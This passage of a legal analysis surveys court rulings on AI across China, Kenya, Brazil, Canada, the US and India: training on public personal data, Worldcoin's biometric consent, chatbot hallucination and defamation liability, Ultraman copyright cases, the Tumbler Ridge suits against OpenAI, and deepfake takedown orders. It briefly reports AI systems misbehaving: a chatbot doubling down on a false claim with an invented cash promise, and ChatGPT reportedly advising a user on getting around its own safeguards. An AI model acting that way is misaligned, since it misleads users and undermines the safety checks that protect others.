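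The court's main reason for the rule, according to explanatory notes that You Yunting summarises, is that public data inevitably includes personal information and asking everyone for consent would create huge technical and commercial obstacles. This explains why developers need an exception but does little to show how wide it should be, because asking everyone gets harder as a company takes more people's information, which makes the argument strongest for the companies that take the most.

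The notes also give the example of a platform that tells users it will not train on their posts and then does so, which may go beyond the reasonable scope. You Yunting infers that a platform that announces training in advance would stay within it. This inference has some support, since the Beijing Internet Court was willing to treat a platform's announcement as part of its contract with Tang. But an announcement mainly affects what users could expect, and a judge would still have to consider how sensitive the posts were and whether the model needed them.

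People also keep some protection for information they have made public. Under article 5, anyone who uses AI to trace and analyse a person's public phone number or social media accounts to uncover private facts violates that person's privacy.

### Faces and medical details

Article 6 is least clear about sensitive information, which under Chinese law includes biometric data, meaning bodily features that can identify someone, such as a face or a voiceprint. You Yunting explains that a company may handle sensitive information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient need and under strict protection. It must also obtain the person's separate consent to that particular use, because agreement to a privacy policy as a whole doesn't count.

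Judges could therefore read article 6 in two ways. A strict judge could require separate consent whenever a developer trains on faces, even those in public photographs. A more lenient judge could treat a photograph as ordinary information until someone uses it to identify or degrade the person in it. You Yunting thinks the Supreme People's Court prefers the lenient reading but could not adopt it openly because of what the statute requires. In its notes, the court classes faces as biometric data and asks developers to take more care with them, but leaves judges to assess the risk in each case.

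Suppose a teacher in Chengdu has a public page that names her school, describes her treatment for depression and shows her in a holiday photograph. A developer could probably train a language model on the name of the school. Using the account of her treatment would be riskier, even though she published it herself, because the notes list medical information as sensitive. The photograph is the hardest to judge. On the lenient reading, a developer could use it to teach a model what human faces look like, but would probably need her consent to teach a model to recognise her.

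You Yunting doubts that developers can keep those two purposes apart. A model trained on photographs labeled with names can easily produce new pictures of a particular person, and a filter on its output may be the only thing preventing this. He describes a leading Chinese video model that freely generated Hollywood stars on its first day but blocked them on its second, after film studios protested. The company had presumably added a filter rather than retrained the model, since a large model can't be retrained overnight.

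In the blogger Liao's face-swapping case, the Beijing Internet Court had already required consent for one use of a publicly visible face. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) lists the case among the court's typical cases on AI. Article 6 would not necessarily change the result, since the company put Liao's videos into a product and did not use them to train a model. The Opinions deal separately with cloning faces and voices, which generally requires consent.

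### How to refuse

A person can keep her information out of training by expressly refusing, but article 6 does not specify whom she should tell. It also does not specify what a developer must do if she objects after training, when deleting her posts from the developer's files would not change the model.

Most people will never find out that a developer copied their posts. Wang Wanqing's *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径* (2026) lists people's difficulty in controlling their published data as one of the main problems with a permissive approach, and proposes that developers disclose their training data so that people can intervene. Article 6 does not require this disclosure. The power to demand a developer's training records, as Zhao describes it, applies in copyright cases.

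You Yunting expects developers to continue to keep their training data secret, because the Opinions have not settled whether developers may train on public faces and voices. If they do, the right to refuse will mostly help people who refuse in advance, perhaps through a platform's settings or a notice on their own page. Courts would also have to decide whether such a notice counts as an express refusal.

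China's Personal Information Protection Law presumes that a company is at fault once it has infringed someone's rights in her data, and the Opinions preserve special rules of this kind. But the claimant still has to show that the developer used her information, and that the use was unlawful, before the presumption applies.

### Kenya's ruling on iris scans

The leading Kenyan case concerned iris and face scans that nobody had made public. Worldcoin, a digital identity and cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, used a device called the Orb to take the scans and confirm that people were human. Kenyans who enrolled received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, and more than 350,000 registered within a week of the launch, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University. The law on consent that the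 judge applied also governs AI developers that collect face or voice data in Kenya, although the dispute was not about training a model.

In June 2022, Kenya's data protection commissioner told the company behind the project to restrict its processing of personal data. The company's lawyers emailed back that September to say it would continue. In August 2023, the Katiba Institute, which litigates constitutional rights, and four other organisations took the matter to court. Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled largely in their favour in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025).

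She found several breaches of the Data Protection Act 2019. The companies had started collecting data before validly registering with the commissioner. They had not carried out the required impact assessment, a study of the risks to the people concerned. They had sent the data abroad without showing that they met the act's conditions, and had not obtained valid consent. She held that processing people's data without proper safeguards and informed consent also violated the right to privacy in article 31 of the constitution.

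The act defines consent as an express, free, specific and informed indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or "a clear affirmative action". Justice Aburili held that people must know what data a company is collecting and why, how it will use and share the data, what the risks are, and that they can withdraw consent. Worldcoin's explanations were vague, and its local agents had often accepted the terms on users' behalf. She added that a single consent cannot cover a broad and indefinite range of uses, because Kenya's regulations require consent for each processing operation.

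That last point could cause AI developers the most trouble, because a company that collects voices for a general-purpose model cannot list everything the model will eventually do. The company could argue that training is a single operation and that later uses of the model do not involve the recordings. Justice Aburili did not have to consider that argument, and another Kenyan judge might accept it.

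Her reasoning about payment is less convincing. She wrote that vulnerable people might find the tokens an "irresistible incentive", and concluded that people had not consented freely. But even if some people felt pressure, others may have enrolled freely. Medical researchers often pay volunteers without invalidating their consent. A developer that offered a modest fee for voice recordings and explained the risks properly might still obtain valid consent in Kenya, particularly since the judge also relied on how little Worldcoin had told people. The companies' other breaches would have made the collection unlawful even if nobody had received a token.

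The ruling also opens a way to court for people who do not know that a company holds their data. Under the act, only a person whose data is at stake can complain to the commissioner. The companies argued that the organisations should have exhausted that procedure before suing. Justice Aburili held that the organisations could not exhaust a procedure that was closed to them, and that Kenya's constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest. She also rejected the argument that judicial review applies only to public bodies, because the bill of rights binds private companies too.

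The organisations had much better evidence than ANI had in Delhi, because the commissioner had corresponded with the company for months, supported the organisations in court and supplied the detailed account that persuaded the judge. A private claimant who suspects a developer of misusing her data will rarely have evidence from a regulator. *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty* (Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska, 2026) places the Kenyan response among a growing number of actions in which local agencies use existing law to assert control over new technology.

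Justice Aburili quashed the decision to collect the data. She prohibited further collection without an adequate impact assessment or with consent induced by Worldcoin's cryptocurrency. She also gave the companies seven days to erase the biometric data under the commissioner's supervision. RegTech Africa reports that the commissioner's office has since said the data is gone, and the Katiba Institute has welcomed the deletion. The order applies to the data and does not mention software the companies might have improved with it. A developer under a similar order could delete its recordings but argue that it may keep the model it trained on them, which is likely to be worth far more.

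The organisations also asked her to compel the authorities to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, which would have taken her closer to making policy. She refused because the commissioner had shown that work on such rules was under way and that the act needed amending.

### Facial recognition claims in Brazil

Brazilians who sue over facial recognition often rely on consumer law, although the country has had a data protection law since 2018. Biometric Update's *Brazilians are winning court claims for AI failures, including on facial recognition* reports that a survey by the law firm TozziniFreire found 140 decisions since 2010 in which AI directly caused the claim. Claimants won 64% of these cases on appeal. In one dispute, a ride-hailing platform removed a driver because its software did not match the driver's face to the registered account.

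The survey counts ordinary algorithms as AI, and 49 of the cases were mainly about bank fraud, so the success rate is weak evidence about personal data. Consumer law fits the driver's complaint because a faulty service caused the harm. It would be less useful to someone whose photograph was copied by a developer for training, because that person may never have been the developer's customer.

### Whether the rulings share a principle

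Courts in different countries might share the principle that making information public is not consent to its use. Article 6 is formally consistent with this principle, because it lets a developer train without consent and does not treat a public post as an agreement. In practice, though, the result is close to presumed consent, since a person's silence favours the developer. Silence could not count as consent under the Kenyan act, which requires a statement or a clear affirmative action.

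The Worldcoin ruling leaves open whether Kenyan courts would reject the Chinese approach. Worldcoin scanned people in person and relied on their consent, whereas a developer that copied public posts would probably rely on another legal ground. Kenya's act allows some processing without consent and lets companies collect data indirectly if the person has deliberately made it public. A Kenyan judge might therefore allow some training on public posts, although the developer would still have to register and assess the risks where the act requires it.

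The two courts come closer to agreeing that permission for one use does not automatically extend to a very different one. Justice Aburili required consent for each operation, and Chinese judges must consider which uses a person could have expected when she made her information public. But a Kenyan company that relies on consent has to explain the use beforehand, while a Chinese developer can train first and argue later that people should have expected that use.

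The Chinese test also depends on what people know about AI. Someone who posted about her job in 2012 could hardly have expected a language model to learn from the post, while someone who posts the same thing in 2026 probably expects it. If judges apply this factor literally, they will protect older posts more than new ones, and the reasonable scope will widen as more people learn about AI training, even if nobody has agreed to have their posts used.

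## Who is liable when AI output is false or infringing

On 29 June 2025, a man in China named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about 14,400 US dollars) if the information proved wrong. After Liang pasted in details from the university's website, the chatbot acknowledged the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

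The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) calls it China's first case on a provider's liability for an AI hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. The court announced its reasons on social media but had not released the judgment by February 2026, so outsiders have relied on summaries. This is probably the case the president of the Supreme People's Court cited to the national legislature in March 2026, since Dang reports the same two grounds for it, due diligence and no actual harm.

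### Why neither the promise nor the mistake cost the company anything

Liang argued that the company owed him the money its chatbot had offered. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a binding promise or act as a company's agent or messenger. The promise could bind the company only if it was really the company's own. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (宋 and 吴, 2026) reports why the court decided it was not. The company had not used the model to set or convey such a commitment, and it had never indicated that it would stand by whatever the model generated. Ordinary business practice also gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer.

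Another user in China, a security guard, drew wide attention after a chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date to sign the contract, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The court's reasoning would defeat his claim too. But it might not protect a shop that sets up a chatbot to quote its prices, because the shop would be using the software to convey its own terms.

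Liang also claimed compensation for the false information itself. Chinese law makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so the outcome depended on whether the chatbot was a product or a service. The court classed it as a service, which meant Liang had to prove fault. It relied partly on the name of the 2023 regulation on "generative AI services". It also reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use against which an inspector could test it, that wrong information is not usually highly dangerous, that a provider cannot adequately foresee or control each answer, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

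The kind of loss he alleged made this harder. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money on checking facts and pursuing the company. These are purely financial losses, and the court held that it could not infer wrongdoing from them alone, as it might from an injury to someone's property or reputation. It had to find that the company had breached a duty of care, and it described three such duties:

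- A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific and timely warning when a question touches on a major interest, such as personal safety or property.
- It must use the accuracy measures that are standard in the industry, such as retrieval-augmented generation.

The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It had also completed the government's security filing and showed that it used retrieval and other safeguards. The court found that the company was not at fault. It also found no loss, because Liang offered no evidence of one and the error had not materially affected his decision about where to apply.

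The last finding is the strongest part of the ruling, and Liang would have lost on it under almost any rule. The finding on warnings is weaker. A standing notice that answers may be wrong does little to help a user when the chatbot repeats a false answer after he has challenged it. Choosing a university is a major decision, and the court could have asked for a warning at that point in the conversation. Providers of medical, counselling or companionship services will probably not get the same leniency, because the court wrote that they must meet higher technical requirements and take special steps to protect users.

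### The airline that had to honour its chatbot's advice

A Canadian tribunal had earlier ruled against Air Canada over its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

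In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, an old civil wrong. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

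The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. Rivers held that this did not excuse Air Canada, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more reliable than another. He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, including taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental development of older law on companies' liability for their pre-programmed tools. The small claims ruling binds no other court. Neither side had a lawyer arguing the case; Moffatt appeared alone, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared company might at least have made the case closer.

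Although the Canadian and Chinese rulings had different outcomes, both required fault, which makes them easier to reconcile. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answer about the airline's own terms against one page of its website. Liang's chatbot was asked about a university unconnected to its provider, and the provider would have had to check every other subject that users might raise as well. Moffatt also spent money because of the answer, while Liang could not show any loss.

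Many companies build customer chatbots on another company's model. Suppose an insurer's chatbot of this kind wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers floods. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the insurer would probably have to compensate her if she relied on the answer. The model's developer could cite the Hangzhou ruling and argue that it had taken the usual precautions. If that argument succeeded, the insurer would bear the loss unless its contract required the developer to share it, and a small business is unlikely to get such a term from a frontier developer.

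A prominent warning on the insurer's website might weaken the customer's claim that she reasonably relied on the chatbot. Rivers did not have to consider that possibility. But a company that warns customers not to believe its chatbot's answers about its policies is asking them to check those answers, which he thought they should not have to do.

### Two rulings on Ultraman

Copyright owners have had more success than Liang. A Shanghai company sued two Chinese AI platforms over pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and won both times, though the courts gave different reasons.

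The first defendant ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator. Users who included the word "Ultraman" in a request received recognisable pictures of the character. On 8 February 2024 (Ma and colleagues), the Guangzhou Internet Court held the company directly liable for copying the character and making the copies available online. Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *China GenAI Litigation Update* that the court did not ask whether the company knew about the pictures, could have prevented them, or was less to blame than the user. They read this as a form of strict liability. The court considered fault only when it assessed damages.

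The Hangzhou Internet Court took a different approach and held that the company behind a platform called Tentacle AI was not directly liable for infringement, according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*. An appeal court upheld the ruling. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train LoRA models, small add-ons that steer a large image generator towards a particular subject or style. Other people could then use the add-ons to produce new pictures of him. The court found that the users had decided what the platform generated and who would see it, and that the company had not uploaded or published the pictures or conspired with those who did.

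The company was still liable for contributing to its users' infringement, because it had failed to take reasonable care. The court accepted that a platform cannot screen everything in advance, but it considered how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, how widely the add-ons could spread it, how the platform made money, and what the company had done to prevent it. Everyone in the business would recognise Ultraman, and a platform that profits from add-ons has reason to check the popular ones.

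The court nevertheless refused to order the company to delete all its Ultraman material. Users might be studying or enjoying stored pictures in private, and the copyright owner or its licensees might be using the platform too.

Much of the difference between the Guangzhou and Hangzhou rulings comes from their facts, although Ran and colleagues present them as two competing approaches. In Guangzhou, the user supplied only a few words and the likeness of Ultraman came from the company's system, whereas in Hangzhou, users supplied the pictures and trained the add-ons themselves. A company has a weaker case for blaming its users when they contribute only a character's name. The Guangzhou court's treatment of fault is a workable compromise. An order to stop generating Ultraman does not punish anyone, so it need not depend on blame, but a company that could not have prevented the pictures has a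 fair argument for paying less in damages.

A platform can avoid liability entirely by taking reasonable care. In November 2025 a district court in Shanghai held a user directly liable for infringing copyright in Medusa, a character from the series *Fights Break Sphere*, but cleared the AI platform. Li and colleagues report that the platform had a complaint procedure and terms telling users to respect intellectual property, and that the court saw no evidence of fault. Those precautions are modest, and if they were always enough, few platforms would be liable for what their users make. Ma and colleagues list blocked prompts and keyword filters among the other measures courts consider, and they say that platforms that profit from infringing content must take more care.

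### Fault and notice under the Chinese Opinions

The Supreme People's Court's Opinions, like the Hangzhou ruling against Liang, make fault the general basis for liability. Zhao lists the factors judges should consider, including how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control that harm.

One judge might excuse a developer that could not have understood why its model produced a false answer, while another might expect a developer to test a system more thoroughly if it sells it without understanding it. The second view is more attractive because the first would reward developers for knowing less about their models.

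The Opinions also apply the Civil Code's existing notice rule for websites to AI-generated content that violates personality rights, such as the rights to reputation and likeness. According to Lv, a provider that promptly deletes the content after receiving a notice can avoid paying compensation. A user who deliberately writes prompts to obtain harmful output may also be liable.

Deletion works well for a social media post, but a chatbot can generate the same accusation again for the next person who asks. For copyright cases, *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (Xiong Qi, 2025) proposes applying the notice rule to AI platforms by analogy with websites that store users' files. But if a particular prompt reliably produces infringing content, Xiong thinks the necessary measures may include changing the model's parameters. That would be far more expensive than a filter, which can block a name or phrase within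 minutes. A filter is easier to evade, though, and may block legitimate questions about the person who complained.

Cheng Xiao (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* that the notice rule should not protect AI providers at all. He notes that the rule exists for companies that carry or store what other people have written. A chatbot's developer chooses the training data, has workers label it, and designs the software that learns from it. Chinese regulations also require providers to take measures against false and harmful content. In his view, the output is therefore the provider's own act, and a person whose reputation suffers should be able to sue a careless provider without complaining first.

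Cheng wrote this six months before the Supreme People's Court took the opposite position. The court reasoned that no provider can review every answer in advance. This shows that a provider is often blameless before it receives a complaint, but not that it always is. For example, a company might know from its own tests that its model regularly generates false criminal records for people with common names. Under the Civil Code, even a website that knows or should know of a user's wrongdoing must act without waiting for a complaint. Judges could answer much of Cheng's objection by applying the same condition to chatbots.

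### False statements about people

Cheng argues that a chatbot's false statement about a person does no legal harm under defamation law until a third party sees it, because reputation is what other people think of that person. A dentist who asks a chatbot about herself and reads that she lost her licence has no claim on that basis alone. She would have to show that a patient or colleague received a similar answer, but the provider holds the records of other people's conversations.

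A woman whom a chatbot falsely accuses might persuade a friend to type the same question, to show that someone else had read the answer. But a court could doubt that the answer had damaged her reputation, since the friend knew it was false. A notice to the provider may be more useful to her than a lawsuit, because she can ask the provider to stop the accusation without first proving who has read it.

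Liability is simpler to assign when a user creates the insulting material and shares it. Cheng describes a Beijing Internet Court case in which Sun used AI to turn the claimant's profile photograph into anime-style pictures with bare breasts. Sun posted one in a photography chat group they both belonged to, and kept making them after the claimant objected. The court treated the software as a tool and held Sun liable for damaging the claimant's reputation, because Sun had decided to generate the picture and share it with the group.

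Claims against providers are harder to win. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the American case that Cheng cites, a talk-show host sued over a false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court dismissed the case, partly because he had not proved that OpenAI was at fault. But a provider in China lost a well-known dispute that helped to prompt the Opinions.

Xu Wei (2025) argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that damages against AI providers should be low, because providers are usually careless rather than malicious and each answer reaches few people. He would not make a provider pay for harm that occurs after a user republishes the answer, and would rarely award damages for distress. Instead, he suggests that the provider send a correction to the users who saw the false statement.

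That remedy suits chatbots well because a provider can often identify those users, whereas a newspaper cannot identify everyone who read an article. But his assumption about limited reach is doubtful for a popular service. A false answer about a politician or a local doctor could appear in thousands of separate conversations, and that person would have no way to count them.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

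Liang could not prove any loss. CTILS notes that the Hangzhou ruling leaves open what a provider must do when an AI system contributes to mental harm or death, especially among children and other vulnerable people. Canadian families are now raising a related question in an American court.

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI has admitted that it had banned her ChatGPT account over its contents, and she had opened another. Seven suits from victims' families were already before a federal court in California when school staff and students announced 30 more (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2 September 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it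 had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On 21 September the province announced its own suit in California (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026).

The claimants allege that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report her conversations to the police. In one respect, this is easier to prove than a complaint about a false answer. Liang had to show that a complicated system lacked proper safeguards, whereas these claimants can point to a particular decision by people at the company, who banned the account but did not alert the police. The harder question is whether the law required OpenAI to report the conversations. A broad duty to report could prevent some violence, but it would also lead companies to give the police the private conversations of many users who intend no harm.

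Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the suits over the shooting. OpenAI argues that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that the province's courts are "best suited" to decide questions about its police, schools and mental health care. In Ontario, by contrast, OpenAI had contested a Canadian court's power to hear the news publishers' copyright claim.

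By November OpenAI was also arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional free speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That argument relies on the American constitution, so OpenAI could not use it in the same form before a Canadian judge applying Canadian law. It is also a better defence against claims about what ChatGPT generated than against claims about the company's failure to call the police.

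The company had also asked to keep the chat records sealed, but it has since lost that request, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The magazine Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards and obtain information about violent scenarios. If the records confirm this, the claimants will have evidence about the system's output as well as the company's silence.

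### Whether claimants can prove fault

Few claimants begin with evidence like that. The usual objection to fault liability is that users cannot show what went wrong inside a system they cannot inspect. Liang could see the warnings on his screen, but not how often the model made mistakes about universities or what its developer had done about those mistakes. The company supplied that evidence, and it chose what helped its case.

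Xiao Wan, a judge of the Hangzhou Internet Court, defends the fault rule in comments that 宋 and 吴 published with their account. She argues that an ordinary product has a fixed form and a known range of risks, while a chatbot composes a new answer each time. She fears that strict liability at this early stage could discourage companies from innovating. She advises the public to treat chatbots as aids for drafting and searching, and to check what they produce.

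Her fear about innovation is plausible, but the court's published reasons contain no estimate of the cost. Under strict liability, claimants would still have to prove a loss and show that the answer caused it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and one in a thousand contains a false statement. If one in ten thousand of those false statements causes a provable loss of 1,000 yuan, the provider would owe 10,000 yuan a day, or 3.65 million a year. If one in a hundred did, it would owe 365 million a year. These figures are invented, but they show that the burden depends as much on how often mistakes cause losses as on how often the model is wrong. Without estimates of both, it is hard to say whether strict liability would hold the industry back.

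The court's reasons for refusing to call a chatbot a product are also hard to reconcile with its account of reasonable care. It said no workable quality standard exists for a general-purpose chatbot, yet it expected providers to reach the market's average reliability, which assumes reliability can be measured. A developer may be unable to predict a single answer about a university, but it can ask its model ten thousand questions about universities and count the errors. Another weakness is that a company can satisfy the duty to use industry-standard measures by being no worse than its competitors, even if they all do too little.

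Chinese judges have limited freedom to go further. Zhao explains that strict liability and presumed fault, under which the defendant must disprove fault, apply only where a law specifically provides for them. Applying either one to all AI systems would need legislation, so the Supreme People's Court could not have done so in its Opinions. It could, however, have encouraged judges to treat some chatbots as products.

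Judges can make fault easier to prove. Cheng would treat a provider's breach of its regulatory duties as negligence in itself, so a claimant could rely on the rules about training data and labelling without showing how the system produced a particular answer. The Opinions require developers to produce training records in copyright cases, and courts could extend that duty to test results and complaint logs in other disputes.

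*Moffatt* offers a simpler method. Rivers did not examine the chatbot's software. He found that Air Canada had not taken enough care because the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy and the airline could not justify the difference. When the airline failed to produce evidence of its reduced fares, he assumed that the evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure. A judge could treat a developer's missing test records the same way. The claimant would still have the burden of proof, but a developer that kept no records, or refused to show them, would run a serious risk of losing.

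## How courts respond to deepfakes and cloned voices

A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that convincingly shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. The person shown usually wants it taken down before anyone argues about who was careless, so speed matters more than in disputes over chatbots' mistakes. Indian judges have issued many takedown orders. Verma (2026) writes in *Borrowed Clothes* that in almost any week of 2026, a film star, cricketer or television personality brought such a complaint to the Delhi High Court.

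These claimants rely on personality rights, a person's legal control over the use of their name, face, voice and likeness. No Indian statute creates these rights, so judges have derived them from other laws.

### A right built from privacy, passing off and copyright

The actor Anil Kapoor sued in Delhi in 2023 over many uses of his face and voice. One company collected fees by advertising him as a motivational speaker. Others sold T-shirts, key rings, face masks and ringtones. Some people had used AI to put his face on actresses' bodies or turn him into a cartoon character, and fake pornographic videos of him were circulating. Kapoor also wanted to stop the sale of goods with the word "Jhakaas", Marathi slang for "superb" that he had made famous in a film.

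In the Delhi High Court's *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2023), Justice Prathiba Singh granted an interim injunction covering all of this. She relied mainly on *R. Rajagopal* (1994), a Supreme Court case about a magazine's plan to publish a condemned prisoner's life story. The court there held that the constitution's guarantee of life and liberty implies a right to privacy, and that using someone's name or likeness without consent can violate that right, whether or not the use is an advertisement.

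Privacy is a good basis for a complaint about fake pornography, but it is less suited to a complaint about key rings bearing Kapoor's image. He has made a career of selling his image, and his main objection is that someone else sold it without paying him.

Kapoor also relied on passing off, which stops traders from misleading customers into thinking someone is connected with their goods. That fits the fake speaking engagement, but it fits pornographic deepfakes poorly because few viewers think the actor endorsed them. Justice Singh therefore added dilution and tarnishment, trade mark doctrines that protect a brand's image even when nobody is confused.

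Copyright helps performers least, because a film's producer usually owns the copyright in the film. Performers have a separate moral right under section 38B of the Copyright Act to object when someone distorts their performance. The singer Arijit Singh relied on this right in Bombay a year later, but a cloned voice singing a song he never recorded does not obviously distort any of his performances.

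Justice Prathiba Singh wrote that she had "no doubt" Kapoor's name, likeness and image deserved protection, for his family's sake as well as his own, without specifying which law covered which use. Her reasoning was enough to decide his application, but it gives little guidance to someone who is not famous and has no brand to dilute.

In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP and Ors* (2024), Justice R.I. Chagla of the Bombay High Court set out a clearer test, under which a claimant must be a celebrity, be identifiable from the defendant's use, and show that the use was for commercial gain. A schoolteacher whose former boyfriend makes a fake nude picture of her and sends it to her colleagues would fail this test. She is identifiable, but she is not a celebrity and he earned nothing, so she would have to rely directly on privacy or on criminal law.

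The Delhi High Court has slightly loosened the first requirement. In January 2026 it protected Akira Nandan after an AI-generated film put him in the lead role without his permission and showed him in romantic scenes that never took place. According to Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors*, the order protects non-celebrities who have a "noticeable presence" in entertainment. Nandan is the son of the film star and politician Pawan Kalyan, so the order goes only a little way towards protecting ordinary people.

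In August 2026, the same court framed several questions of law in a suit by Aaradhya Bachchan, the daughter of two film stars, according to Bollywood Hungama's *Aaradhya Bachchan case* (2026). One was whether the reputation of her family's name "flows down generationally", as Hindustan Times' *Aaradhya Bachchan case* (2026) reports. The court would not need to answer that question if it based her protection on privacy and dignity, which a child has regardless of who her parents are.

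### What happens in a typical suit

The Delhi High Court case *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), brought by a cricketer, shows whom these claimants usually sue. The first of its 19 defendants is "Ashok Kumar", India's equivalent of John Doe, a placeholder for people the claimant has not identified. The others are seven Facebook and Instagram accounts, four businesses, one X account, the platforms Amazon, Flipkart, Meta and X, and two government departments that can have websites blocked. The seven Facebook and Instagram accounts are all listed at the address of Meta's office in Gurgaon, presumably because Sharma did not know who ran them.

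A claimant usually asks for an order *ex parte*, meaning before the other side has been heard. In Arijit Singh's suit, Justice Chagla accepted that warning the defendants would defeat the purpose of the application. Indian law normally requires parties to a commercial dispute to try mediation first, but judges waive this in urgent cases. If the usual tests for an interim injunction are met, the judge forbids the defendants to use the claimant's name, face or voice.

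Court orders to platforms matter most because many of the people who post deepfakes are unknown or unlikely to obey. The actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan sued in September 2025 over fake YouTube videos, a website posing as her official one, and a chatbot that impersonated her and made sexual remarks. According to the legal news site Verdictum, the court gave Google 72 hours after notice to take down the links she had listed and gave two government departments seven days to have them blocked.

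The platforms must also help to identify the posters. In the Delhi High Court case *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan v. Aishwaryaworld.com & Ors* (2025), Google's lawyer objected that Rai Bachchan had given Google's address for two YouTube channels. Google then undertook to provide any names, addresses and contact details it held for the channels, and the court gave it seven days to do so. A claimant can use such details to replace a placeholder with a named defendant, though a forger may have registered under a false name.

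An order limited to listed links is easy to evade, because anyone can upload the same video again at a new address. To deal with this, Justice Prathiba Singh told the government departments to block any further links to pornographic videos of Kapoor. Justice Chagla wrote that his order could operate as a "dynamic injunction", which extends to new copies as they appear. The YouTuber Bhuvan Bam had to file a fresh application in the Delhi court in April 2026, three months after his first order, according to Live Law's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown Of Deepfake Content* (2026).

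According to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*, the court's final order of 24 August 2026 gave the journalist Rajat Sharma, who runs the channel India TV, a more convenient arrangement that lets him send new links directly to Meta and Google. They must acknowledge his request within 24 hours, then examine it under their own policies and act within another 36 hours. If they do nothing, he can return to court.

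This saves Sharma the cost of repeated applications and keeps judges from watching every new clip. It also moves the first decision to a company, which must decide whether a video is a deepfake, a parody or a real interview that Sharma dislikes. The person who posted it may not get a hearing.

### From fake videos to the tools that make them

Arijit Singh went further than Kapoor by suing companies whose software cloned his voice. One platform held a dataset of 456 of his songs and let any user upload a recording and convert it into his voice. Other defendants published tutorials on how to do this.

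Justice Chagla provisionally held that offering a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights. Under this rule, Singh did not have to find each user who had made a fake song. The judge was also struck by Singh's decision to refuse all brand endorsements for several years, which a synthetic voice would have made pointless.

The order was interim, and Justice Chagla had heard only Singh's lawyers. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, nevertheless describes Singh as having won and calls this the first Indian judgment on generative AI tools and music. A website that lists "Arijit Singh" on its menu is easy to hold liable, but it is less clear how to treat the developer of a general-purpose voice model that copies whatever sample a user supplies. The judge's words cover such a model too, although its developer may never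 have heard of Singh. A court that followed the Hangzhou court's reasoning in the Ultraman case would ask what that developer had done to prevent misuse.

Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and her husband, the actor Abhishek Bachchan, asked the court to order Google to ensure that infringing YouTube videos were not used to train other companies' AI models, according to Reuters' *Spooked by AI, Bollywood stars drag Google into fight for 'personality rights'* (2025). YouTube lets people who upload videos agree to share them for AI training. The couple argued that a fake video could do harm when people watched it and again when a model was trained on it, according to a longer version of the report on GDN Online. The court asked Google for a written response.

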